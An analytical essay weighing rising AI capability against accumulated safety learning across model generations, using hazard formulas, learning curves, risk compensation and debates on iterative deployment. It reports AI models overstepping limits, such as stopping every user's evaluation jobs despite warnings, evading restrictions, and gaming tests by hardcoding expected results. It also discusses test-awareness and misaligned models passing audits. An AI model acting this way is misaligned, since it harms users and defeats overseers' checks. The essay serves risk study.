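# Does each new generation of frontier AI carry more risk or less? Rising capability against accumulated safety learning

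## The question: more capable models, more experienced developers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each releases a stronger model every few months. A stronger model can do more damage when it fails or when someone misuses it. But its developer has also had more time to improve training methods, build protections around its models and learn from earlier mistakes. So it isn't obvious whether a new generation makes a catastrophe more or less likely than the previous one did.

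Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows both trends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the best-aligned model the company had released, by a significant margin, meaning that its conduct came closest to what the company intended. It also says the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic model so far. In tests, adversarial attempts to get harmful help from the model succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half. But when a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job on a server, it stopped all similar jobs for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful. Reckless actions had become rarer, but they did more damage because the model was more skilled and people gave it more freedom.

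The danger may rise with each generation because capability grows faster than what developers learn about safety, or fall because the learning grows faster. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released on the same day as the system card, contains evidence for both hypotheses. The company put the overall risk from the model's own misaligned actions at "very low, but higher than for previous models", and expected that it would need to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. It also reported better monitoring and alignment tests than it had when it released Opus 4.6, and saw an achievable path to significant improvement, at least for the failures it had already identified. A third possibility is that the danger falls for some harms and rises for others, in which case any single verdict on "AI risk" would average opposite trends.

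### The basic terms

The dispute is over the hazard per generation, which is the chance that a given generation causes a catastrophe while it is in use, given that none has happened before. This condition separates each generation's risk from the risks of earlier generations. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the hazard from past catastrophes, and the evidence concerns its components instead.

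Suppose a landlord employs a series of electricians in one block of flats, each more skilled than the last. The hazard is the chance that the block burns down while a given electrician works there.

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, including dangerous tasks. A senior electrician, for example, can rewire a building, while a junior one can change sockets. Propensity is how often a model takes a harmful or unauthorised action when it has the chance, as an electrician might bypass a fuse to finish a job on time. Exposure is how much people use a model, how much access they give it, and how little they check its work. For the electrician, exposure depends on how many flats they work in, whether the landlord has given them a master key, and whether anyone inspects the wiring afterwards.

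A safeguard is any measure outside the model's own dispositions that prevents, detects or limits harm. The block has circuit breakers and smoke alarms; a language model may have a classifier (a program that screens requests or answers), monitoring of its actions, or limits on who can use it. Alignment is how closely a model's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. It is broader than propensity because it includes the electrician's aims, and therefore what he or she would do in a new situation.

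Anthropic splits the problem in a similar way. For a model to cause harm by its own misaligned action, it must attempt something harmful and succeed. Evidence on alignment helps show whether the model would make the attempt, while evidence on monitoring, security and the model's ability to get around them helps show whether the attempt would succeed.

Much of a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt, and is adjusted so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn a bad habit, much as an electrician paid a bonus for the number of jobs closed per day might learn to skip the final check. One of Anthropic's examples is a model that learns in training to write the expected test results into its code, and then does the same in real use.

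A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks. The one for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long and covers the model's general ability, alignment, hacking skill and knowledge useful for weapons. Outside groups, including government organisations, ran some of the tests, but the developer writes the card and decides what goes into it.

### Generations and the time between them

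A model generation is a newly trained frontier model, or group of models, that replaces its predecessor as the developer's most capable. Version names don't reliably show when a new generation starts. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview but were weaker, so neither starts a generation. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 form one generation because they share the same underlying model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

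| Release date | Developer | Model | Days since the developer's previous generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 125 |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 87 |
| 5 August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | – |
| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 97 |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 111 |
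| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 29 |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 84 |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (selected partners only) | 61 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 49 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 63 |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | 84 |
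| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | 69 |

From the first Claude in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's generations came 119 days apart on average. Since then the average has been 78 days, or 69 if the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.5 of September 2025 counts as a generation. Most of the shortening happened in spring 2025, and the gaps have since varied between two and four months, with no clear further trend. OpenAI's four gaps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 average 65 days, excluding the February 2026 coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra followed later in 2026.

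These counts are rough because some entries are much smaller steps than others and the table includes only models that the companies announced. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents that pair as an upgrade. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses an unreleased "Model 2" alongside Mythos 5. Model 2 was slightly more capable overall, so by the definition above it was a generation that the public never used.

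Shorter gaps between generations matter partly because they fit more generations into a year. When the hazards are small, the yearly risk is roughly the hazard per generation times the number of generations that year. Going from 119 days to 78 raises that number from about three to nearly five, so the hazard of each Anthropic generation would have had to fall by about a third just to keep the yearly risk constant. Some of that fall might happen automatically, since a model used for fewer days has less time to go wrong. But old models remain available after a new one arrives. Anthropic still offered Opus 4.1 at the end of May 2026, after three stronger generations had followed it.

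The gaps also limit how much developers can learn from one generation before building the next. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its own staff on 24 February, nineteen days later. That left almost no time for lessons from the public's use of Opus 4.6 to shape its successor's design. Safety learning within the generation was faster, taking weeks. In the six weeks before the announcement, the company saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving the earlier versions, and adjusted the training at several points. But this learning came only after incidents had occurred. Anthropic had held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely, and still did not know how much risk the early versions posed. Its automated tests had trouble imitating the long sessions on networked computers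 in which the problems arose.

Anthropic normally takes some reassurance from the record of earlier models, reasoning that a similar training process should give a similar result. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because capability had jumped more from Opus 4.6 than it had between previous releases.

Calendar days may be the wrong unit for measuring the gap between generations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. If AI speeds up safety work less than capability work, the same ten weeks between generations bring more capability growth per unit of safety learning. If it speeds up safety work more, the shorter gaps matter less than they seem to.

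### Misuse by people and misaligned action by models

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with a model, for instance by asking for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a company's network. Misaligned action is harm that a model causes by acting against the intentions of its developers and users. The shutdown of other people's evaluation jobs is an example, since the researcher hadn't asked for anything like that. Anthropic's threat model for misalignment excludes intentional misuse and what the company calls "honest mistakes".

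Developers worked on misuse first. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) notes that the company's safety policy had until then come into force mainly to address high-stakes misuse by humans. The report, which Anthropic released as practice for possible future obligations, rated the risk of misaligned autonomous action separately. Developers have therefore had less time to learn how to address misaligned action than misuse, which is one reason to expect the two risks to follow different trends.

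Another reason is that they respond to different measures. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, willingness to cooperate with misuse fell sharply, but the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws rose so much that Anthropic kept the model from general release and gave it to organisations that maintain important software. Two months later, the company released Fable 5 to the public with a filter on requests. According to Axios, Fable 5 hands certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to the less capable Opus 4.8. Such a filter can greatly reduce the hazard from misuse, but it does little to stop a model from taking a reckless step during an innocent coding task, because nothing in the user's request looks dangerous. Anthropic said at launch that it expected Fable 5's alignment to be similar to that of Mythos 5, since the two are the same underlying model.

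The published assessments have moved separately. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In November it kept that rating for Mythos 5.2, while a measure relevant to misuse went up. Expert teams used the model on a demanding biology exercise, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz, who quotes these figures from the system card, calls the results a modest improvement and agrees with Anthropic that they do not cross its next threshold for biological risk. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The figures measure only capability, so they do not show whether the hazard from misuse rose, which depends on the safeguards and on who has access.

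The two kinds of harm can also combine. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, raises the possibility that unauthorised users could gain access to Mythos Preview and cause a loss of control, perhaps without meaning to. A few outsiders reportedly did gain access on the day it was announced. Someone who removes safeguards to misuse a model also removes protections against the model's own errors, so a failure to prevent misuse can increase the risk from misalignment.

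### Evidence that bears on the question

Different kinds of evidence measure different parts of the hazard. Running the same behavioural test on successive models can show whether propensity is falling, provided that the models do not behave better because they recognise the test. This is a serious caveat, because Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings and found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural suite. Tests of dangerous abilities show how fast capability grows, and deliberate attacks on safeguards show whether the protections keep up. Training experiments provide more evidence about causes, and can show whether a fix removes a bad behaviour or only teaches the model to avoid it when observed.

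Risk ratings and expert surveys address the hazard itself, but they are judgements, and many of the people making them work for the developers. Incident records are the nearest thing to a direct observation of harm, but a rising count could come from heavier use or better reporting, so it means little without some measure of exposure to divide it by. Older industries have longer records, which can show when organisations get safer as their technology grows more powerful and when they don't. For AI companies, much depends on whether the people who learned the lessons are still there, so staff departures and dissolved safety teams are relevant too. Rules and company commitments can change the time between generations and what a developer must show before deploying the next one, so a trend measured under one set of rules may not continue under another.

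## What makes the hazard per generation rise or fall

A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous, and a simple formula shows when this happens. Suppose people hand a generation $N$ high-stakes tasks during its period of use, where "high-stakes" means that a bad enough action in the task could start a catastrophe. In each task there is a chance $p$ that the model attempts something harmful. Safeguards miss the attempt with chance $m$, and a missed attempt becomes a catastrophe with chance $c$. The hazard per generation, $H$, is then roughly

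$$H \approx N \times p \times m \times c$$

$N$ measures exposure, $p$ is propensity, $m$ is how leaky the safeguards are, and $c$ depends mostly on capability.

Strictly, the product $Npmc$ is the expected number of catastrophes, which, unlike a probability, can exceed one. If the tasks are independent, the hazard is very close to $1 - e^{-Npmc}$. A product of 0.01 gives a hazard of 0.995%, a product of 0.1 gives 9.5%, and a product of 1.39 gives 75%. So the simple formula works up to about 0.1 and is badly wrong above 1.

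Even a small product can hide risk, because multiplying averages misses the case where a model misbehaves mostly in the tasks where it can do the most damage. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected it to be rare, but possible, that an unusual context would both reliably trigger a misaligned action and offer a good opportunity for impact. The formula also treats each attempt separately, although catching one attempt can stop the rest. Anthropic thinks that catching even a low percentage of attempts to sabotage its safety research would probably be enough, because staff would then search for similar ones. Some harms also require many small acts. A model that quietly did poor work on safety research would have to do so very often to matter. The formula fits best where a single success could be serious, as when a model launches an unmonitored copy of itself.

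### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. The newer model makes harmful attempts one-tenth as often, but people delegate five times as many tasks to it, and each missed attempt is four times as likely to end in catastrophe.

| | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes tasks handed over | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Chance of a harmful attempt per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
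| Chance that safeguards miss an attempt | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that a missed attempt becomes a catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Hazard per generation | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The hazard doubles, since 5 × 4 ÷ 10 = 2. But the older model makes 100 harmful attempts and the newer one only 50, so a developer who counted incidents would see an improvement. To keep the hazard constant, the developer would also have to halve the share of attempts that the safeguards miss.

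The general condition is easier to see in growth rates. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$g_H = g_N + g_p + g_m + g_c$$

Each $g$ is the change in the natural logarithm of a factor from one generation to the next. The hazard falls only if harmful attempts and safeguard misses together shrink faster than exposure and severity together grow. In the example, exposure adds 1.61, severity adds 1.39 and propensity subtracts 2.30. The total is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so the hazard doubles.

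Anthropic concluded that it had to speed up its work on mitigations, which goes slightly beyond this condition. Under the formula, steady progress would be sufficient if it were fast enough. Progress must accelerate if it is currently too slow, as the higher rating for Mythos Preview implies, or if capability growth speeds up.

Capability affects $m$ as well as $c$. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, a more capable model chooses less intuitive methods, which are harder to oversee casually, so $m$ rises. People also have a natural incentive to oversee it less, which raises both $m$ and the number of tasks it handles alone.

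### Learning from experience

How fast the failure rate can fall depends on learning, and the best-studied model of learning comes from manufacturing. According to Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aeroplane production, unit cost tends to fall by a constant fraction every time cumulative production doubles. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested a forecasting method based on the law against data for 51 products and technologies and found that it worked reasonably well.

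Suppose an AI model's failure rate $f$, meaning the chance per task of a harmful attempt that safeguards miss ($p \times m$), behaves like a production cost. Then

$$f = f_0 \left(\frac{E}{E_0}\right)^{-w}$$

where $E$ is cumulative experience, $f_0$ and $E_0$ are the starting values, and $w$ is the learning exponent. Each doubling of experience cuts the failure rate by the fraction $1 - 2^{-w}$, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the learning rate. An exponent of 0.32 means a 20% cut per doubling, and an exponent of 1 means a 50% cut. For minerals and fossil fuels the exponent is mostly about zero, so learning isn't guaranteed.

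If experience grows exponentially at rate $r$, then $E = E_0 e^{rt}$, and substituting this into the formula gives

$$f = f_0 e^{-wrt}$$

The failure rate therefore falls exponentially, at a rate equal to the learning exponent times the growth rate of experience.

The growth in use that provides this experience also raises exposure. Suppose experience is the number of tasks that models have done so far. Under steady exponential growth, the number of new tasks per period doubles as often as the cumulative total does. With a 20% learning rate, each doubling multiplies failures per task by 0.8 and tasks per period by 2, so total failures per period rise by 60%. In general, total failures grow at rate $r(1 - w)$. They fall only if $w$ is above 1, which means that every doubling of experience more than halves the failure rate. If severity is also growing, $w$ must be higher still for total harm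 to fall. For a fivefold increase in experience to produce the tenfold improvement in the worked example, the failure rate would have to fall by about 63% per doubling.

Of course, developers don't learn only from use. Research can lower the failure rate without any deployment, and this adds a separate time trend $\tau$. The hazard then falls if

$$wr + \tau > r + g_c$$

with all the rates measured over the same period. Other technologies suggest that such a trend can be large. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a finding that experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the falling cost of military products in the Second World War. It is hard to tell the two apart, though. As Lafond and colleagues explain, when experience grows smoothly, Wright's law gives almost the same forecasts as a plain exponential trend. A steady fall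 in failures across AI generations would therefore not show that deployment caused it. Causation can also run backwards, since a cheaper product sells more and a safer model probably gets more use.

### Knowledge that wears out

Developers also lose knowledge. People leave, teams dissolve, and unused skills fade. If know-how depreciates at rate $k$, useful experience follows

$$\dot{E} = q - kE$$

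where $\dot{E}$ is its rate of change and $q$ is the new experience arriving per unit of time. When $q$ is constant, $E$ levels off at $q/k$ and the failure rate stops falling, however long the developer goes on. When $q$ grows exponentially, $E$ eventually grows at the same rate, and depreciation makes the failure rate higher without changing how fast it falls. So depreciation does the most damage once the flow of new experience levels off, or when a large loss comes suddenly.

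Knowledge can also lose value because the models change. A method for overseeing one generation may not work on the next, even if everyone who developed it is still there. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this kind of loss. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock $S$ that multiplies the hazard by $e^{-S}$, so adding 0.69 to $S$ halves the hazard. The stock changes according to

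$$\dot{S} = \ell - d\dot{F}S$$

where $\ell$ is the new knowledge gained per month, $\dot{F}$ is the speed of capability growth and $d$ sets how much knowledge a capability gain destroys. If learning and capability growth both continue at constant speeds, the stock settles at $\ell/(d\dot{F})$. Doubling the speed of capability growth therefore halves the stock of safety knowledge that a developer can sustain.

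Gan illustrates how much this could matter with a numerical scenario. Over 18 months, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Both figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, a developer pauses for a year at the start and moves the research computing power this frees to safety. If all the safety knowledge gained carries over to later models, the probability of catastrophe falls to 15%. If half of it is lost, the probability falls only to about 31%. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so $\ell$ is a guess too.

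### Hazard per year

The hazard per year can rise even if the hazard per generation falls. At Anthropic's recent pace of nearly five generations a year instead of three, the yearly hazard would still be about a fifth higher if the hazard per generation fell by a fifth.

Whether the hazard per generation rises or falls depends on where the hazard comes from. Gan separates state hazard, the danger of using a model of a given capability, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard builds up the longer a model is in use, while step hazard builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

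Suppose a developer halves the time between generations and learns nothing new. If all the hazard is state hazard, the hazard per generation halves only because each generation lasts half as long, and the yearly hazard stays the same. If all of it is step hazard and the steps stay the same size, the hazard per generation doesn't change and the yearly hazard doubles. If the steps are also half as big, the yearly hazard stays the same. A trend in hazard per generation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the time between generations and the capability gained in each.

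Slower development isn't always safer in this model either, because waiting allows time to learn but also adds months of state hazard. In Gan's scenario, an extra month at the start, with the usual share of computing power going to safety, lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117. Waiting after month 15.9 of the 18 raises it, because the AI system already in use is dangerous by then and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

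### Trust raises exposure

People give more tasks to a model that fails less often, so exposure depends partly on propensity, although the formula treats them as separate. The extra exposure can more than cancel the extra caution. Anthropic's system card illustrates this with mountaineering guides. A careful, experienced guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to the most dangerous parts of the mountain.

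The Institute for Security and Technology, which quotes the analogy in full, calls it faulty. The institute argues that it makes the risk look like a matter of trust between a client and an expert the client is free not to follow. In its view, people are more like passengers on an aircraft, with AI as the engine and, to some extent, the plane itself. This is a fair point about who chooses the risk, since a developer can decide to delegate more while outsiders bear much of the harm. But the same arithmetic applies to the aircraft, because a more reliable one may also fly more often and on harder routes.

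Whether total failures rise or fall depends on how strongly delegation responds to a lower failure rate. If delegation rises by $s$% whenever the failure rate falls by 1%, total failures fall when $s$ is below 1, stay the same when it is 1, and rise when it is above 1. In the worked example, delegation grew fivefold while harmful attempts became ten times rarer, which corresponds to an $s$ of 0.7. Those two changes alone would have halved the hazard, but severity also rose fourfold, so the hazard doubled. The hazard can therefore rise even when extra delegation offsets only part of an improvement.

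Trust also weakens the checks on a model's work. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it didn't rely on the model for any critical part of its research without human review or other checks for errors. It counted this limited trust as a protection against a model deliberately doing poor safety research, but expected the protection to weaken as models became more reliable.

Peltzman (1975) made a similar argument about car safety in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*. He argued that safety rules made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises Peltzman's claim that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives the rules saved inside them.

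Later work mostly found a much smaller effect. Robertson pointed to several studies in which seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests have found some offsetting, but used aggregate data, which don't follow individual drivers. For ordinary motorists, then, $s$ is probably above zero and well below 1.

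By contrast, according to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. This is weak evidence about anything else, since it covers one sport over eleven seasons. Still, a racing driver gains far more from extra speed than a commuter does, and a developer competing for customers is arguably closer to the racing driver.

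Cars are also an imperfect comparison because a seat belt doesn't make a car more useful. A new AI model usually is more useful than the last, so people would delegate more to it even if they ignored its better safety record. The guide is a better analogy because an experienced guide gets harder climbs mainly for being more skilled.

### Risk that rises and then falls

Safety learning also depends on how much a society is willing to spend on it, and that may change as the danger grows. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model this choice for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Technology, $A$, grows at a constant rate $g$ and sets how much society could consume. A planner chooses the fraction $x$ that society does consume and gives up the rest for safety,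 either by spending on protection or by banning risky production. The hazard rate is

$$\delta = \bar{\delta} A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard, and giving up consumption lowers it.

While society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot compared with the future. If technology starts at a low enough level, the planner at first spends nothing on safety, and the hazard grows at rate $\alpha g$. As society gets richer, extra consumption matters less relative to survival. Past a certain point, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the hazard starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the path pollution takes as a country gets richer.

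The result requires $\beta$ to be larger than $\alpha$, which means that the hazard would fall if society held its consumption constant and put all further growth into safety. It also requires extra consumption to lose value quickly enough, which in the model means that a parameter $\gamma$ is above 1. Otherwise the hazard doesn't fall fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run. The same logic applies to model generations. If the hazard starts at 1% and falls by a fifth with each generation, the hazards of all future generations add up to 5%, whereas they add up without limit if the hazard stays at 1%.

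In the paper's simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. With the paper's parameters, the hazard declines by 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

Faster growth can lower the total risk in this model, because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and becomes rich enough to pay for safety sooner. In the abstract of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) claim only that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. The conclusion is less clear when the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. Without a policy response, faster development then raises the total risk if the hazard grows more than proportionally with speed.

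### Whether the result fits a race between developers

The wealth effect is far too slow to matter from one AI generation to the next. The simulated economy grows by 2% a year, so it would grow by only about 0.4% in the 78 days between Anthropic's recent generations, which can hardly change anyone's willingness to pay for safety. Very fast AI-driven growth would speed up the effect, but it would also speed up capability growth.

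It is also unclear whether safety spending can outpace the danger, as the condition on $\beta$ and $\alpha$ requires. In an earlier version of the theory, Aschenbrenner, writing alone, warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the scale of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a related result for developers: whether cheaper inputs make AI safer depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power.

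The worst-fitting assumption is that a single planner weighs the whole danger against the whole benefit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that poor policy could weaken or reverse their result about faster growth. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling. In a 2019 forum discussion of the theory, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of falling behind a competitor can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich a society becomes.

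*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, replaces the planner with competing developers. Each developer gets the full benefit of arriving earlier and a better chance of winning the market, but counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, which is a third when there are three developers. In Gan's main scenario, three developers get through the same dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance. The racing figures are inputs, since Gan sets the strength of competition so that the developers race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that real developers race this fast. It does show that developers can move much faster and at much greater risk when racing than when coordinating, even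 if a catastrophe would destroy everything they stand to gain.

More safety research closes only part of the gap. If every developer had to put 25% of its computing power into safety research, instead of the 5% in the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Even the common rule maximises only the developers' joint payoff and leaves out everyone else's losses, so it isn't what a planner acting for society would choose.

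## Arguments for and against learning by deployment

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing AI models in steps, so that experience with each one makes the next safer. It relies on experience reducing the failure rate faster than wider use and greater capability add to the harm. OpenAI is the policy's best-known defender, though its argument has changed over the years.

### OpenAI's case, from GPT-2 to 2025

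In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company feared misuse, so it withheld the full model and its code and let a few news outlets try a demo. Critics called the danger overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI released a partial version, then the full model months later.

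By 2023 OpenAI had set out a general argument for learning by deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so developers should release weaker systems first and learn from them. It expected this to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios and give people and institutions time to adapt while the stakes were low. OpenAI also said that safety progress had to increase relative to capability progress, and that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted.

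OpenAI's 2025 *How we think about safety and alignment* ties the case for learning by deployment to a view of how AI progresses. In a discontinuous world, AI jumps from toy problems to changing the world, and developers can only practise for the jump by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. In a continuous world, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI now believed in the continuous world, where "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the discontinuous view.

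Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the GPT-2 decision, disputed this history. He said the staged release, with lessons shared at each step, was already iterative deployment and was not motivated by a belief in sudden AGI. He also thought the new account shifted the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to hold a model back would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

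This disagreement about history matters for policy because both cautious and permissive policies can be called iterative deployment. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, but only if developers also use it to find out when to stop. He thinks the GPT-2 release worked as intended, because nobody knew whether the model was harmless and OpenAI tested this while it could still switch the model off.

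OpenAI's best recent evidence for learning by deployment comes from a model that only its own staff could use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, it got around restrictions in ways that OpenAI's tests hadn't caught. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access. This is good evidence that real use exposes failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence for releasing models to the public, since OpenAI learned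 all of it from internal use.

### Bumpers

Samuel Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, is more pessimistic but proposes a similar policy. He expects AI systems that can automate much of AI research to arrive before anyone understands alignment well enough to predict whether a given attempt at it will work. In *Putting up Bumpers*, he proposes relying instead on catching and fixing misalignment, and compares the checks for it to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

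Developers audit a model at several points in training, using many methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, and try again. When the signs stop, they release the model gradually and monitor it, and if they see a serious warning sign in use, they look for the cause again. Bowman doesn't think any single check is reliable enough, but he expects half a dozen good ones to catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early AGI system, because the model would have to evade all of them at once.

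The plan depends on the hypotheses that the loop ends after a fairly small number of attempts and that a model which passes is very likely to be aligned. Bowman points out that repetition undermines the second hypothesis, because each time developers discard a model that fails the checks, they select slightly for models that can pass while misaligned. He thinks developers could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without much damage if all the checks work well, but even a handful of rounds could be too many if there are only two or three checks.

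The danger also depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose, for illustration, that well-aligned models always pass the checks and that 1% of misaligned models pass too. If nine training attempts in ten produce an aligned model, only about one passing model in 900 is misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred does, about half of the passing models are misaligned. Developers would then need about 50 attempts on average to get a pass, so a long run of failures is a reason to distrust the eventual success. If developers trained models directly against the checks, more than 1% of misaligned models would pass, and a larger share of the passing models would be misaligned.

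### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI developers, unlike most scientists, won't be able to keep retrying after a failure. At some point somebody will run the first system capable enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he calls this the first critical try. Developers may have learned from thousands of weaker systems by then, but they won't have tested their methods at the level where failure is fatal, because nobody would survive a failed test to learn from it. Yudkowsky's claim is that developers are not on course to solve alignment in time for that first try, not that alignment is impossible in principle.

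The argument holds even if capability rises smoothly, since some system will still be the first that could overpower humanity. Smoothness matters because it makes the last harmless system more similar to the first dangerous one.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, granted in a 2022 essay that people can probably fix any problem they can see and retry. He argued that most of the danger therefore lies in cases where they can't do one or the other. A very fast rise in capability would create such a case, and so would a model that behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly. Wentworth also described a more ordinary way for problems to go unseen. When developers train a model on human approval, they reward work that looks good to the raters, which also favours problems the raters don't notice. If he is right, a long series of successful fixes should lower estimates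 of the total risk, but most of the remaining risk will come from problems that developers can't fix this way.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks current models are quite well aligned but expects alignment to get substantially harder. He finds it plausible that developers will be able to tell reliably that a model is misaligned and still have no good way to fix it, except by training against the signal that exposed the problem. That training could remove the signal and leave the misalignment in place. Observed misbehaviour would then fall towards zero, which would look like progress. The same could happen if a model got better at recognising tests. Developers also have a commercial reason to train away visible bad behaviour, whether or not they have found its cause.

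### Replies from people who expect gradual progress

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI, agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagrees that they can learn little beforehand. In his view, they can deliberately build small models that fail in similar ways, measure how far their tools for reading a model's internal workings fall short, and test proposed fixes, much as other engineers do. But nothing forces them to finish this work, because a company may be able to build AGI without having solved alignment, whereas it can't sell a plane that won't fly. Christiano therefore thinks the lack of retries makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

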